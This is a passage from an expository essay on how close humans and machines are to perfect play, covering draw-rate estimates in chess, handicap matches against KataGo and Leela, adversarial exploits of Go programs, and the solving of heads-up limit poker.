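Any estimate of the rating of perfect play inherits these problems of scale. The main attempts also make very different assumptions:

| Method | Main assumption | Rating of perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| Results of current engines | Perfect play would add little to what the best engine already scores | About 3,700 to 3,800 |
| Shrinking gains from extra thinking time | Gains continue to shrink as they have so far | 3,800 to 5,000 |
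| Draw rates of engines | Draws rise in a straight line to 100% | About 4,400 |
| Draw rates of people and engines | Draws rise in a straight line to 100% | About 5,237 |
| Search depth | Every extra half-move of search adds as much as the last | About 6,900 to 10,000 |
| A player choosing at random among three sensible moves | One of the three always keeps the draw | At most about 10,600 to 15,200 |

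*Perfect play*, a TalkChess thread started by Patrik Karlsson, proposes estimating the rating of perfect play by plotting draw rates against ratings and extending the line to 100%. One participant, megamau, did this with each engine's draw rate against opponents rated within 20 points of it and got about 4,400. Jeremy Rutman combined results from people and engines and got about 5,237.

The estimated rating of perfect play depends heavily on which games are used to extrapolate the draw rate to 100%. A line through the human draw rates of 60% at 2600 and 67% at 2750 would reach 100% at about 3460. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) reports games in which Stockfish played itself at reduced strength, with draw rates of 1.1%, 12.8% and 16.2% at nominal ratings of 1320, 2000 and 2500. A line through the first and last of these figures reaches 100% at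 about 9000, and a line through the last two at about 14,800. The pattern did not recur in games run by a newly written program on different hardware. In the TCEC finals, where the openings changed, the draw rate fell as engines improved, so a line through those results would never reach 100%.

The relation between ratings and draws also shifts over time. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* found that players rated 2000 after the Covid interruption drew about as often as players rated 2144 had before it. Even a correct forecast of when draws reach 100% would not give the rating of perfect play. H. G. Muller, a moderator of the forum, observed that two closely matched engines will draw every game once the difference between their imperfections is too small to produce a win.

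**Search depth.** Ferreira (2013) had the engine Houdini play 24,000 games against itself, looking between 6 and 20 half-moves ahead. He estimated that the deepest version would have a human rating of 2894 and that an extra half-move of search was worth about 66.3 points. A 40-move game has 80 half-moves, and an engine that could search all of them would play perfectly. Extending the trend gives

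2894 + 60 × 66.3 ≈ 6,900.

The result is about 10,000 for a 64-move game, a typical length for games between computers. The calculation is weak because it assumes that the 80th half-move adds as much as the 20th. Kai Laskos, another participant in *Perfect play*, found that extra thinking time brought smaller and smaller gains, and estimated the ceiling at between 3,800 and 5,000. Rating compression contributes to the shrinking gains, because the same improvement in moves earns fewer Elo points when most games end in draws.

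One way to estimate an upper bound on the rating of perfect play is to imagine a player who avoids absurd moves but chooses at random among three sensible ones. Suppose chess is a draw and exactly one of the three moves keeps the draw each time. The player then draws a 40-move game against a perfect opponent with probability (1/3)⁴⁰. A draw is worth half a point, so the expected score is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, which the Elo formula converts to a gap of roughly 7,750 points. Carlsen is surely better than this player, so adding the gap to his record rating gives a ceiling of at most about 10,600. For a 64-move game, the ceiling is about 15,200.

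In practice, more than one sensible move often keeps the draw. If two of the three sensible moves always kept it, the bound for a 40-move game would fall to about 5,800. The bound could also be too low, since a perfect player might prolong the game to give the opponent more chances to make a mistake. Nobody has tested the Elo formula on players who would draw one game in ten billion billion.

The lowest estimates of a perfect player's rating imply that the best engines are already almost perfect. In *Chess is a Draw*, Graham Laight suggested a maximum of around 3,700 if other tests confirmed that chess was as drawish as it seemed, although he had previously expected well over 4,000. Quisinsky proposed a maximum of 3,750 to 3,800, based on results against weaker engines. He estimated that Stockfish scores about 83.5% against the other engines he tests, and that even a perfect engine would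 score only about 92.5%, because weaker engines can sometimes hold a draw from a balanced opening. Under the Elo formula, that increase is worth about 155 points, roughly the gap between Stockfish's rating of 3,575 and his proposed maximum.

His limit of 92.5% is based on how often weaker engines draw against Stockfish, and another player might win some of those drawn games. The limit also applies only to the opponents and openings he selected, so it doesn't contradict a CCRL list that already has an engine rated above 3,800.

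Lyudmil Tsvetkov thought all such low figures greatly underestimated the room for improvement, and he put the rating of perfect play above 6,000. He based this on his view that engines could add many more features to their evaluations and search, but he gave no calculation. None of the methods is good enough to establish a number.

### Two meanings of perfect play

The estimates disagree partly because "perfect play" can mean two things. In the usual sense, a perfect player never makes a move that worsens the result it can force against any opponent. If chess is a draw, that player never loses. But many moves in a drawn position may keep the draw, and the definition doesn't determine which of them the player chooses.

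A player that picked at random among the moves that keep the position a draw would probably open with an edge pawn as readily as a central one, and would give up small advantages for no reason. Blass expected such a player to usually draw against Stockfish, because it would not set problems that might cause Stockfish to blunder. If it drew every game against engines rated 3,600, its own rating would also be 3,600.

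In the second sense, a perfect player gets the best possible average score against the opponents it meets. It looks for positions that those opponents handle badly, much as the nine men's morris program did. Its rating would be about 3,708 if it won 30% of its games against the same engines and drew the rest, and about 4,112 if it won 90% and drew the rest. Both figures would change with the opponents, so neither would be a fixed property of chess.

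The highest-scoring player might even make moves that lose against perfect play, because a risky trap could be worth more than a safe move if a particular opponent would predictably miss the refutation. Muller therefore warned that perfect chess might not earn the highest rating. Programs built to play at piece odds rely on similar assumptions about human mistakes. In a small-scale example from an experiment quoted in Quisinsky's thread, Stockfish 10 was somewhat better than Stockfish 11 at beating weakened versions of itself, although Stockfish 11 won their direct games with equal computing effort.

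A trap-setting player could score more against Stockfish than a cautious perfect player does, but lose to the cautious player. Elo ratings cannot represent both results, because a higher rating is supposed to predict a better score against everyone. A practical compromise would be a player that uses a complete tablebase to rule out losing moves and lets Stockfish choose among the rest. It would be perfect in the first sense and would probably have a high rating, but the rating would depend on the engine and its thinking time.

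### What frequent draws reveal

The high draw rates are good evidence that the starting position is a draw. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020), AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, played 10,000 games against itself at one second a move and 1,000 at one minute. With more time, it drew more often, and White's average score fell from 51.8% to 50.8%. If White could force a win, we would expect stronger play to find it more often. In the correspondence final, strong players with engines and nearly three years could not beat each other either, so the evidence does not come only from one program playing itself.

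These results still do not prove that chess is a draw. Experts were right that checkers is a draw, but for more than a century they were wrong about the chess ending of two bishops against a knight. A win from the starting position could be too deep for any current engine to find, although these results give no evidence of one.

The draws are much weaker evidence that the players are equal. Leela won four times as many games as Stockfish in a match with 80% draws. Not every engine can reliably draw from the starting position, either. In a TCEC bonus event, Stockfish won 17 of 24 games from that position against engines from lower divisions.

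Draws between top players are even weaker evidence that the players are close to perfect. White starts with an advantage of about a quarter of a pawn and needs about a whole pawn for an even chance of winning, so Black can make several small mistakes and still draw. Opponents often fail to exploit larger mistakes too. In the tenth game of the 2026 world championship match, Sindarov briefly had a much worse position, but Gukesh missed the best move. Sindarov later gained a slight advantage but could not convert it, and the game was drawn (Lichess, *WCC 2026 Round 10*, 2026). Elite grandmasters draw about two-thirds of their games with each other, yet they would lose nearly every game against a modern engine.

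## Go and handicap chess: how large a head start machines can give

When one player wins nearly every game, the score no longer shows how much stronger that player is, but a handicap can. The stronger side starts with less material or a worse position, and the organisers adjust the handicap until both sides score about equally. The size of the handicap then measures the gap in strength.

Handicap games also reveal mistakes that draws in even games can hide. In chess, a side that starts a rook down would almost certainly lose against perfect play, so if it wins or draws, its opponent must have made a mistake that gave up a winning position.

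### What professionals thought a perfect Go player could give

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. To even out a game, the weaker player places extra stones before play begins. Nordic Go Dojo's *Table* explains that one rank of difference between the players corresponds to one extra stone, although many players know that the system is far from perfect.

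Before computers could play Go well, professionals liked to guess how they would do against God, meaning a player who never made a mistake. *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength* (BobMyers, 2005) quotes Bruce Wilcox's book *EZ-GO* as saying that most estimates put God three ranks above the top professionals. One professional reportedly said he would not bet his life against God without a four-stone handicap. The two figures are compatible, because someone betting his life would want much better than even odds.

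Games without a handicap could hardly have tested these guesses. According to the post, the American Go Association assumes that a player one stone stronger wins 83% of such games, though the figure seemed high to the post's author. That rate corresponds to about 275 Elo points. If every further stone added as much, a player three stones stronger would win 99.1% of games and a player five stones stronger 99.96%. A 100-game match would then end 100–0 more than 40% of the time with a three-stone gap and about 96% of the time with a five-stone gap, so a clean sweep would not show which gap was the true one.

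### AlphaGo's matches

DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that this happened a decade earlier than many experts had thought possible. In 2017, a stronger version beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player, by three games to none. Later that year, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee, and 89 to 11 against a later version called Master.

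The score against Master corresponds to a lead of about 363 Elo points, but the 100–0 result gives no finite estimate. Winning margins are not a reliable measure of the gap either, because DeepMind trained AlphaGo to win rather than to maximize its margin, and it gave up points whenever that made victory safer. AlphaGo won its first game against Ke by half a point, the smallest margin possible, but the game was close only in score.

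These matches showed that the best human players were well below the ceiling, but not how far below. Professionals had expected a perfect player to be several stones stronger than they were, and a program winning every even game was consistent with that.

### Shin Jinseo against KataGo with two stones

In July 2026, the top-ranked Go player, Shin Jinseo of South Korea, played three games in Seoul against KataGo, a very strong open-source program that gave him a two-stone handicap. He lost the first game but won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that no professional had beaten KataGo in an official game before.

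Shin also had far more time than KataGo. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), from the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, reports that he had five hours a game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate while he was thinking. The match therefore measured the combined value of two stones and a large time advantage.

The same report values two stones at about 17 points. Shin planned to protect that lead. In the second game he chose a long standard opening sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He also avoided fights where he could. KataGo still recovered about 12 points in that game, and Shin said he had thought at one stage that he was losing.

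Before the third game, Shin had an estimated lead of 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Estimates like this normally assume that both sides will play as well as the program does. Shin won two of the three games, and the first shows how easily a person can lose such a lead. In the third, his lead shrank by about seven points, probably in part because he played safely.

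Three games are too few to show whether two stones make an even match, since Shin's 2–1 record is compatible with a true winning chance from about 9% to 99%. KataGo had previously dominated two-stone games against professionals, and most people in the Go world had expected Shin to lose. Still, the result suggests that the best human, with plenty of time to think, needs a head start of roughly two stones, a smaller gap than a score of 100–0 might suggest.

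A perfect player could give at least as large a handicap as KataGo can, so the match sets a rough lower limit on the gap between Shin and perfect play. The match neither confirms nor refutes the old guess of three stones, partly because Shin is probably stronger than the professionals who made that guess.

### How human play improved after AlphaGo

Shin Jinseo belongs to a generation that trained with programs like KataGo. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues measured the effect of such programs in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). For more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, they used a superhuman program to compare the player's winning chances after the actual move with the chances after the program's choice. The average quality of human moves had changed little for decades, then rose clearly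 after AlphaGo appeared. Professionals also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves became better on average.

A long plateau in human performance is weak evidence of a ceiling. By 2015, full-time Go professionals competing for large prizes had played at a nearly constant level for more than sixty years. They had reached the limit of what they could learn from one another, which an observer at the time could have mistaken for the limit of how well people can play.

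The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. A program scored the moves, so players who copied the openings it rated highly would score better even where the program was wrong. Part of the gain may also come from memorised moves, as in Othello. But imitation of the program's errors probably doesn't explain the whole change, because players who rejected its bad moves would have beaten those who copied them.

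### Chess without a knight, a rook or the queen

Chess players give handicaps, known as odds, by removing some of their own pieces. Volunteers have adapted the self-taught engine Leela Chess Zero to give odds to people online, and by December 2025 their programs had played more than a million games. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the programs on his home computers, published most of the results below in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The time control gives each player's starting time and the seconds added after every move.

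| Leela plays without | Time control | Opponents | Games | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 3 min + 2 s | Hikaru Nakamura | 16 | 87.5% |
| A rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | Grandmasters in the world top 50, average rating 2714 | 59 | 75% |
| A rook | 90 min + 30 s | 17 club players and masters, average rating 2166 | 31 | 71% |
| The queen, against an opponent without a knight | 3 min, or similar | Mostly international masters | 300 | Over 86% |

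Nakamura's score of 12.5% at knight odds was better than that of other top-50 players, who had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version without winning any, according to a May 2025 message from Kaufman quoted by the TalkChess user Father. Nakamura then tried the larger handicap of a rook, which he expected to make more of a difference, but he lost again, 9.5 to 4.5, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

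In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to make a winning score over 30 games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. The early results were so lopsided that he added one second per move to the time limit. Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated above 2700 at blitz, eventually won the prize with a total score of 20–14. Nobody else managed an equal score at the slower limit, and beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average.

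With an extra rook, a perfect player would score 100% against Leela, while the world's best grandmasters scored 25% at blitz. This comparison is better evidence of how much humans could improve than any count of draws, because there is little doubt about what perfect play would score here.

Longer games favour the human. At the Jerusalem event in November 2025, Leela's performance rating at rook odds was 2321, compared with 2909 in the blitz games, although it moved at blitz speed in both. Extra time helps the side with more material because it can check for traps before moving. The Jerusalem field was young and probably underrated, so the true difference may be somewhat smaller. Kaufman estimated that a fair opponent in a slow game would be rated about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds. The second figure depends heavily on a single win against an international master. The grandmaster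 Joel Benjamin had beaten Leela in an earlier slow match at knight odds (*GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*).

The people who won at rook odds usually simplified into a winning endgame, much as Shin avoided fights in Go. They had to play very precisely. The website Lichess rates accuracy by comparing each move with an engine's choice, and no human won with an accuracy below 97%, while some lost with 90–92%.

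### Why specialised programs give larger odds

An ordinary chess engine chooses its moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply. This works well in an even game but poorly when the engine starts a rook down, because it then rates every line of play as lost and has little basis for choosing positions that are difficult for its opponent over easy ones.

Suppose Leela must choose between two losing moves. The first gives up another rook, after which the opponent wins 99% of the time and otherwise draws. The second allows a hidden forced checkmate that the opponent will find 70% of the time, and the game is drawn if the opponent misses it. Leela's expected score is 0.005 with the first move and 0.15 with the second, but an engine that assumes perfect replies will reject the second because it leads to checkmate sooner. Kaufman defended a real choice of this kind in *GM Awonder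 Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, arguing that even a grandmaster might miss the checkmate.

The Leela team began with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself. The English grandmaster Sadler observed that in odds games, creating and maintaining tension matters much more than playing the best moves, and that Leela often has to sacrifice more pawns to preserve its chances. After about a year, volunteers trained neural networks for particular odds. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that these networks were much stronger than contempt alone.

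More calculation can make an engine worse at handicap chess. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that the older Leela programs improved as they examined more positions per move, but only up to about 800 positions when they started without a queen, 10,000 without a rook and 20,000 without a knight. Beyond that, they began to play like ordinary engines, which are weaker in these games. A modified search that avoided the problem gained about 150 Elo points against people online.

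These gains came from a better model of human error, while the ceiling of chess stayed the same. The odds that Leela can give today are therefore only a lower limit on what an engine with an even better model of human error could give.

### Weak programs that beat KataGo

Humans had beaten KataGo before Shin's victory, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* described it as the first human win. Researchers had already found a way to beat the program from an even start by training opponents solely to defeat it, as *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes. These opponents won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, yet amateurs beat them easily, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025).

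The best-known attack exploits groups of stones that form a loop. When one group surrounds another in this way, KataGo misjudges which stones will survive and does not respond until it is too late to save its own stones. Searching longer did not remove the error, and the attack could still succeed when KataGo visited positions ten million times per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

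KataGo's creator, David Wu, tried to repair the weakness by adding such positions to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that a retrained attacker won 65% of its games against a version from December 2023. After Wu added more examples, another attacker still won 56% against a version from May 2024, even when KataGo searched deeply. *Beyond the Board*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that changing the type of neural network did not fix the problem either.

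Wu said in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that by 2026 the program judged the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because loops can combine with other features of a position in too many ways for the training data to cover. People can usually grasp the idea from a few examples.

KataGo is highly exploitable, meaning that an opponent who knows its habits can beat it far more often than its results against professionals would suggest. A program can be far better than every human in ordinary games and still be far from perfect. This weakens one version of the ceiling argument, which uses the best machine as a stand-in for the ceiling, because people have more room to improve than the gap between them and the machine.

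Small boards also give some idea of how far play is from perfect. People had been trying to work out best play on a 7 × 7 board since at least the 1990s. When Wu had KataGo analyse it for months, the program confirmed many of their lines but found a surprising move that gained Black a point under Japanese rules. On 9 × 9, which has less than a quarter as many points as the full board, KataGo kept switching its preferred moves and refuting its earlier choices. Even a network that Wu trained specially for that size still gave uncertain evaluations of many positions.

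### When material outweighs skill

Handicap games measure skill, but the size of the handicap depends on the opponent. Leela can give a rook to a grandmaster at blitz and to a good club player in a slow game. It could not give a rook to a perfect player at any speed, because a perfect player would never lose the advantage. The stronger side recovers a head start only through the weaker side's mistakes, so the largest handicap it can give shrinks as the opponent approaches perfect play.

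Each result also applies only to its own game. A head start of two stones in Go and one of a rook in chess can't be measured in the same unit, and neither has an obvious equivalent in war or business, where the sides can change what they are competing over.

No amount of skill can overcome a large enough handicap, even against a weak player. A beginner can learn in an hour to checkmate a lone king with a king and queen, and will then win that ending against a perfect player.

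## Poker: separating skill from luck

Even a perfect poker player often loses, because the cards can favour the opponent for a hand, an evening or longer. In checkers and Othello, which involve no chance or hidden information, a perfect player never loses from a drawn position. Luck makes it hard to tell how close people are to perfect play in poker, and easy to assume that there is little room for greater skill.

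In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player holds two private cards, and everyone shares five more that appear face up in stages. At each stage, players can bet, match another player's bet or fold, which means giving up the hand. Two players must bet at the start of each hand, and the larger of these bets is the big blind. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. If the big blind is $2, a player who wins 50 mbb per hand earns an average of 10 cents a hand.

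*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) gives 50 mbb per hand as a common benchmark for what a professional hopes to win from a weaker opponent. A player who folded every hand of a two-player game would lose 750 mbb per hand, the average of the two forced bets.

### Optimal play when cards are hidden

A checkers player could publish a perfect strategy in advance and still never lose. But if a poker player bet only with strong hands, opponents would learn to fold whenever that player bet. Optimal poker play therefore includes bluffs, which the player must choose at random so that opponents cannot predict them.

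Suppose there is $100 in the pot and one bet left to make. Anna has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability, and Ben can't tell which. She can bet $100, and he can then call (match the bet) or fold. Her optimal strategy is to bet with every unbeatable hand and half of the worthless ones, so that one bet in three is a bluff. Ben risks $100 to win $200 when he calls, so at this rate of bluffing he does equally well on average by calling or folding. The table gives Anna's average winnings.

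| Anna's strategy | Ben always calls | Ben always folds |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffs with half of her worthless hands | $75 | $75 |
| Never bluffs | $100 | $50 |
| Bluffs with all of her worthless hands | $50 | $100 |

A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy and takes each seat equally often can't lose on average, whoever the opponent is.

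But this strategy does not win the most from weak players. If Ben always calls, Anna earns more by never bluffing, although he can then punish her by folding. Jonathan Little, a professional player, warns that a player who deviates can lose more to an opponent who adjusts quickly than the deviation could have gained.

A strategy's exploitability is how much worse it does on average than an optimal strategy when each faces an opponent who knows it and replies perfectly. Anna's exploitability is zero if she bluffs with half of her worthless hands and $25 if she never bluffs.

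### How researchers solved limit hold'em

Heads-up limit hold'em is a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. In 2015, Bowling and colleagues announced a near-perfect solution, a program called Cepheus. The game has fewer possible states than checkers but was harder to solve, because the best action with one hand depends on how the player would have acted with other hands. A program therefore can't evaluate each position separately.

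Cepheus learned by playing against itself and tracking regret, the difference between what an action would have earned and what the program earned. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that plays rock against paper scores −1. Paper would have scored 0 and scissors +1, so their regrets are 1 and 2, and in the next round the program chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Over many rounds, if one player has a predictable habit, the other accumulates regret for not playing the best reply and starts to play it. The habit then earns less, so the first player gradually drops it.

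The program merged equivalent decision points, which left about 14 trillion, and kept a separate total for every action at each one. Whenever a total fell below zero, it was reset to zero so that an action that had done badly could be used again as soon as it became useful. The calculation took 1,579 rounds and 68.5 days on 200 computers.

The resulting strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb per hand. To decide whether this was close enough to zero, Bowling and colleagues imagined someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, and always made the best possible reply to Cepheus. That person would play about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over a lifetime would have a standard error of

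5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00064 big blinds, or 0.64 mbb.

In this one-sided test at the 95% level (1.64 standard errors), the player could reliably detect only a weakness worth more than about 1.05 mbb per hand. Cepheus's weakness is just under that limit. Its ideal opponent would still have about a 6% chance of being behind after a lifetime of play, so Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved".

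The solution confirmed some expert beliefs and contradicted others. As many players had argued, the dealer should almost never open by just matching the big blind. But some strong players made the final allowed raise in the first round with many hands. Cepheus rarely does this as dealer, and even with a pair of aces it makes that raise less than 0.01% of the time.

### People and older programs against optimal play

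Bowling and colleagues also matched Cepheus against earlier programs from their university. The table gives each program's exploitability and its average loss to Cepheus, both in mbb per hand.

| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris, 2007 | 276 | 26 |
| Polaris, 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean, 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean, 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR, 2012 | 37 | 9 |

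An opponent who knew how the 2008 version of Polaris played could win ten times as much from it as Cepheus did. Cepheus doesn't look for weaknesses, so it profits only from mistakes that lose money against its fixed strategy. As in drawn games of checkers, a player can make many errors and still get a good result against a perfect opponent.

Polaris narrowly lost to professionals in 2007 and narrowly beat them in 2008. Johanson (2016), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, describes the 2008 win as the first computer victory over professionals in a meaningful poker match. If those professionals were about as good as Polaris, they might have lost 20 to 30 mbb per hand to Cepheus, a small gap of about half the professional benchmark. This estimate is rough because the matches were noisy and different styles may do better or worse against Cepheus. Bowling and colleagues report no match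 between professionals and Cepheus.

They do report results for visitors to their website. To avoid mistaking lucky players for good ones, they took 821 visitors with at least 500 games each, ranked them on half of their games and measured their losses on the other half. The bottom fifth lost 225 mbb per hand and the top fifth lost 87. Even a 2003 program lost less, about 75. The best visitors were not necessarily professionals, so these losses don't measure how much experts could improve.

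### Libratus and Pluribus

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to everything they have. The two-player version has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many for the method that produced Cepheus. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes Libratus, a program that first solved a simplified game in which similar hands and bet sizes counted as identical. During play, it worked out a more detailed strategy for the situation it had reached. Overnight, it computed replies to bet sizes that its opponents had used often but its original strategy did not cover.

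In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading specialists over 20 days. It won by 147 mbb per hand, about three times the professional benchmark, and beat each of them individually. The result was highly statistically significant (p = 0.0002), but the p-value implies a standard error of about 40 mbb per hand, so the true margin could plausibly have been anywhere from 70 to 225.

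Pluribus played six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee against losing, so Pluribus could be judged only by its results. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reports two experiments. In one, Pluribus played against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13, and won 47.7 mbb per hand over 10,000 hands (standard error 25.0). In the other, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and together they lost an average of 32.7 mbb per hand (standard error 14.9).

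These experiments could be short because Brown and Sandholm used a technique called AIVAT to remove much of the luck. They knew the probability of every card and of every action that Pluribus might have taken, so they could estimate how much of each hand's result came from a lucky card or a lucky random choice, and subtract it. The correction doesn't favour either side on average, and it reduces the variance by a factor of about nine, which is as useful as playing nine times as many hands. Even with this correction, including the 13 hands that the professionals played beyond the planned number would have raised the program's margin from 47.7 to 50.9.

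Brown told Science News, in *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*, that this margin was roughly what elite professionals hope to win from weaker players. Professionals would consider a margin of that size valuable because their income depends on it.

Since then, programs have continued to improve. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that a program from the training company GTO Wizard beat Slumbot, an established two-player program, by 194 ± 41 mbb per hand. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) describes Slumbot as close to equilibrium, so a program described that way can still have a lot of room to improve. Human players now study with solvers, programs that calculate equilibrium strategies. According to *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026), solvers give exact betting frequencies but not the reasons for them.

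### Stratego and other games with hidden information

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in hold'em. DeepMind's program DeepNash reached human-expert level, according to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). But at the 2023 world championship, it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it.

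*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, a program that cost less than $8,000 to train. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt to him.

Its score of 85% equals a lead of about 300 Elo points. A leading player had earlier said that margins among the top human Stratego players were razor thin because everyone has to take risks. Those players were close to one another in strength but well below the ceiling, as Go professionals were before AlphaGo.

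Other programs have recently surpassed the best people at games with hidden information. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes a program that did this in Fog of War chess, which hides part of the board from each player. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that a program beat the two strongest players of an online war game by 189–67 and 32–18.

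### Measuring luck in poker

American courts have often had to decide whether poker is a game of skill, because the answer can determine whether it is legal to play for money. *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker* (Levitt and Miles, 2011) examines this question using data from the 2010 World Series of Poker, a series of 57 tournaments with more than 32,000 entrants. It classifies 720 players as highly skilled, based on rankings and results from before the series began.

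| Average return on entry fees | Skilled players | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All tournaments | 30.5% | −15.6% |
| Without the largest tournament | 9.8% | −13.8% |

The skilled players made an average profit of more than $1,200 per tournament, while the others lost an average of more than $400. The organisers kept about 7.5% of the entry fees, so an average player would have lost that share of their fee. When Levitt and Miles compared a skilled player with one from the other group, the skilled player finished higher 54.9% of the time. They note that baseball teams that reached the previous season's playoffs win 55.7% of their games against teams that did not.

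The exact returns are less reliable than the direction. A few huge prizes strongly affect the average, and the spread of prizes implies a standard error of about 22 percentage points for the skilled group's return. Previous tournament winners, one of the six groups that Levitt and Miles counted as skilled, lost 14.3%.

Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler, economists at Heidelberg University, compared poker with other games by calculating Elo-style ratings from more than four million online games (summarised in the university's *Skat and Poker*, 2020). The more a game depends on luck, the closer together the players' ratings should be. The standard deviation of ratings was over 170 points in chess, but no more than 30 in poker and the German card game skat. When the researchers replaced every second chess result with a coin toss, the standard deviation for chess fell to 45. They concluded that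 luck accounts for more than half of the outcome in poker and skat. Still, a poker player one standard deviation better than an opponent has about a 75% chance of winning more games over a series of 100.

The spread of ratings depends on who plays as well as on the rules. In a separate study, Lambrecht found that the spread narrows at higher stakes, although the cards are just as random there. One likely reason is that weak players avoid expensive games, so the remaining players are closer in ability. A narrow spread therefore doesn't show that the players are near the ceiling.

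### How many hands reveal an edge

A player's edge is the average gain per hand that comes from skill. Suppose it is 5 big blinds per 100 hands, equal to the professional benchmark, and that results over 100 hands have a standard deviation of 90 big blinds. (The Pluribus experiment implies about 75 before the correction for luck.) The average result becomes distinguishable from zero at the usual 95% level when it is 1.96 standard errors above zero. The number of 100-hand blocks this takes is

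(1.96 × 90 / 5)² ≈ 1,245,

or about 124,000 hands. Even then, the player has only a 50% chance of passing the test, because half of all results will be below average. An 80% chance would take about 254,000 hands. A player with half the edge would need four times as many hands.

| Hands | Expected profit (big blinds) | Standard deviation | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 90 | 52% |
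| 1,000 | 50 | 285 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 900 | 71% |
| 124,000 | 6,200 | 3,170 | 97.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 9,000 | Almost 100% |

Expected profit grows in proportion to the number of hands, but the standard deviation of profit grows only with the square root of the number of hands. Luck therefore dominates a single session and can hide a player's skill. Over a million hands it matters little, and it doesn't limit what the player's skill earns in the long run.

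Short poker tests are easy to misread. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), several language models each played 100 hands against Slumbot. GPT-5-mini won an average of 2.4 big blinds per hand, while the larger GPT-5 lost 0.7. Taken literally, the smaller model's result would be 47 times the professional benchmark. Luck could easily account for the difference between the two models.

In poker, a longer match or a correction for luck reveals a difference in skill that was there from the start, but no amount of extra play can overcome a low ceiling. Two competent tic-tac-toe players will still be level after a million games. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, the maximum score is 25 points. The version of Ataraxos for that game averages between 24.4 and 24.9, depending on the number of players, so even a perfect team could improve the average by no more than 0.6 points.

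Chance is a more serious limit when a contest happens only once. The player in the table has a 52% chance of being ahead after 100 hands. Someone with ten times the edge would still have only a 71% chance.

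## Sport and financial markets: what a small edge is worth

In professional sport and financial markets, highly trained people compete against each other, and the better side often loses. A sports team can use a small advantage only as often as the schedule allows, while a trader may be able to use one thousands of times a day. An edge too small to notice over a football season can therefore earn a trader a lot of money.

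### How often the better team wins

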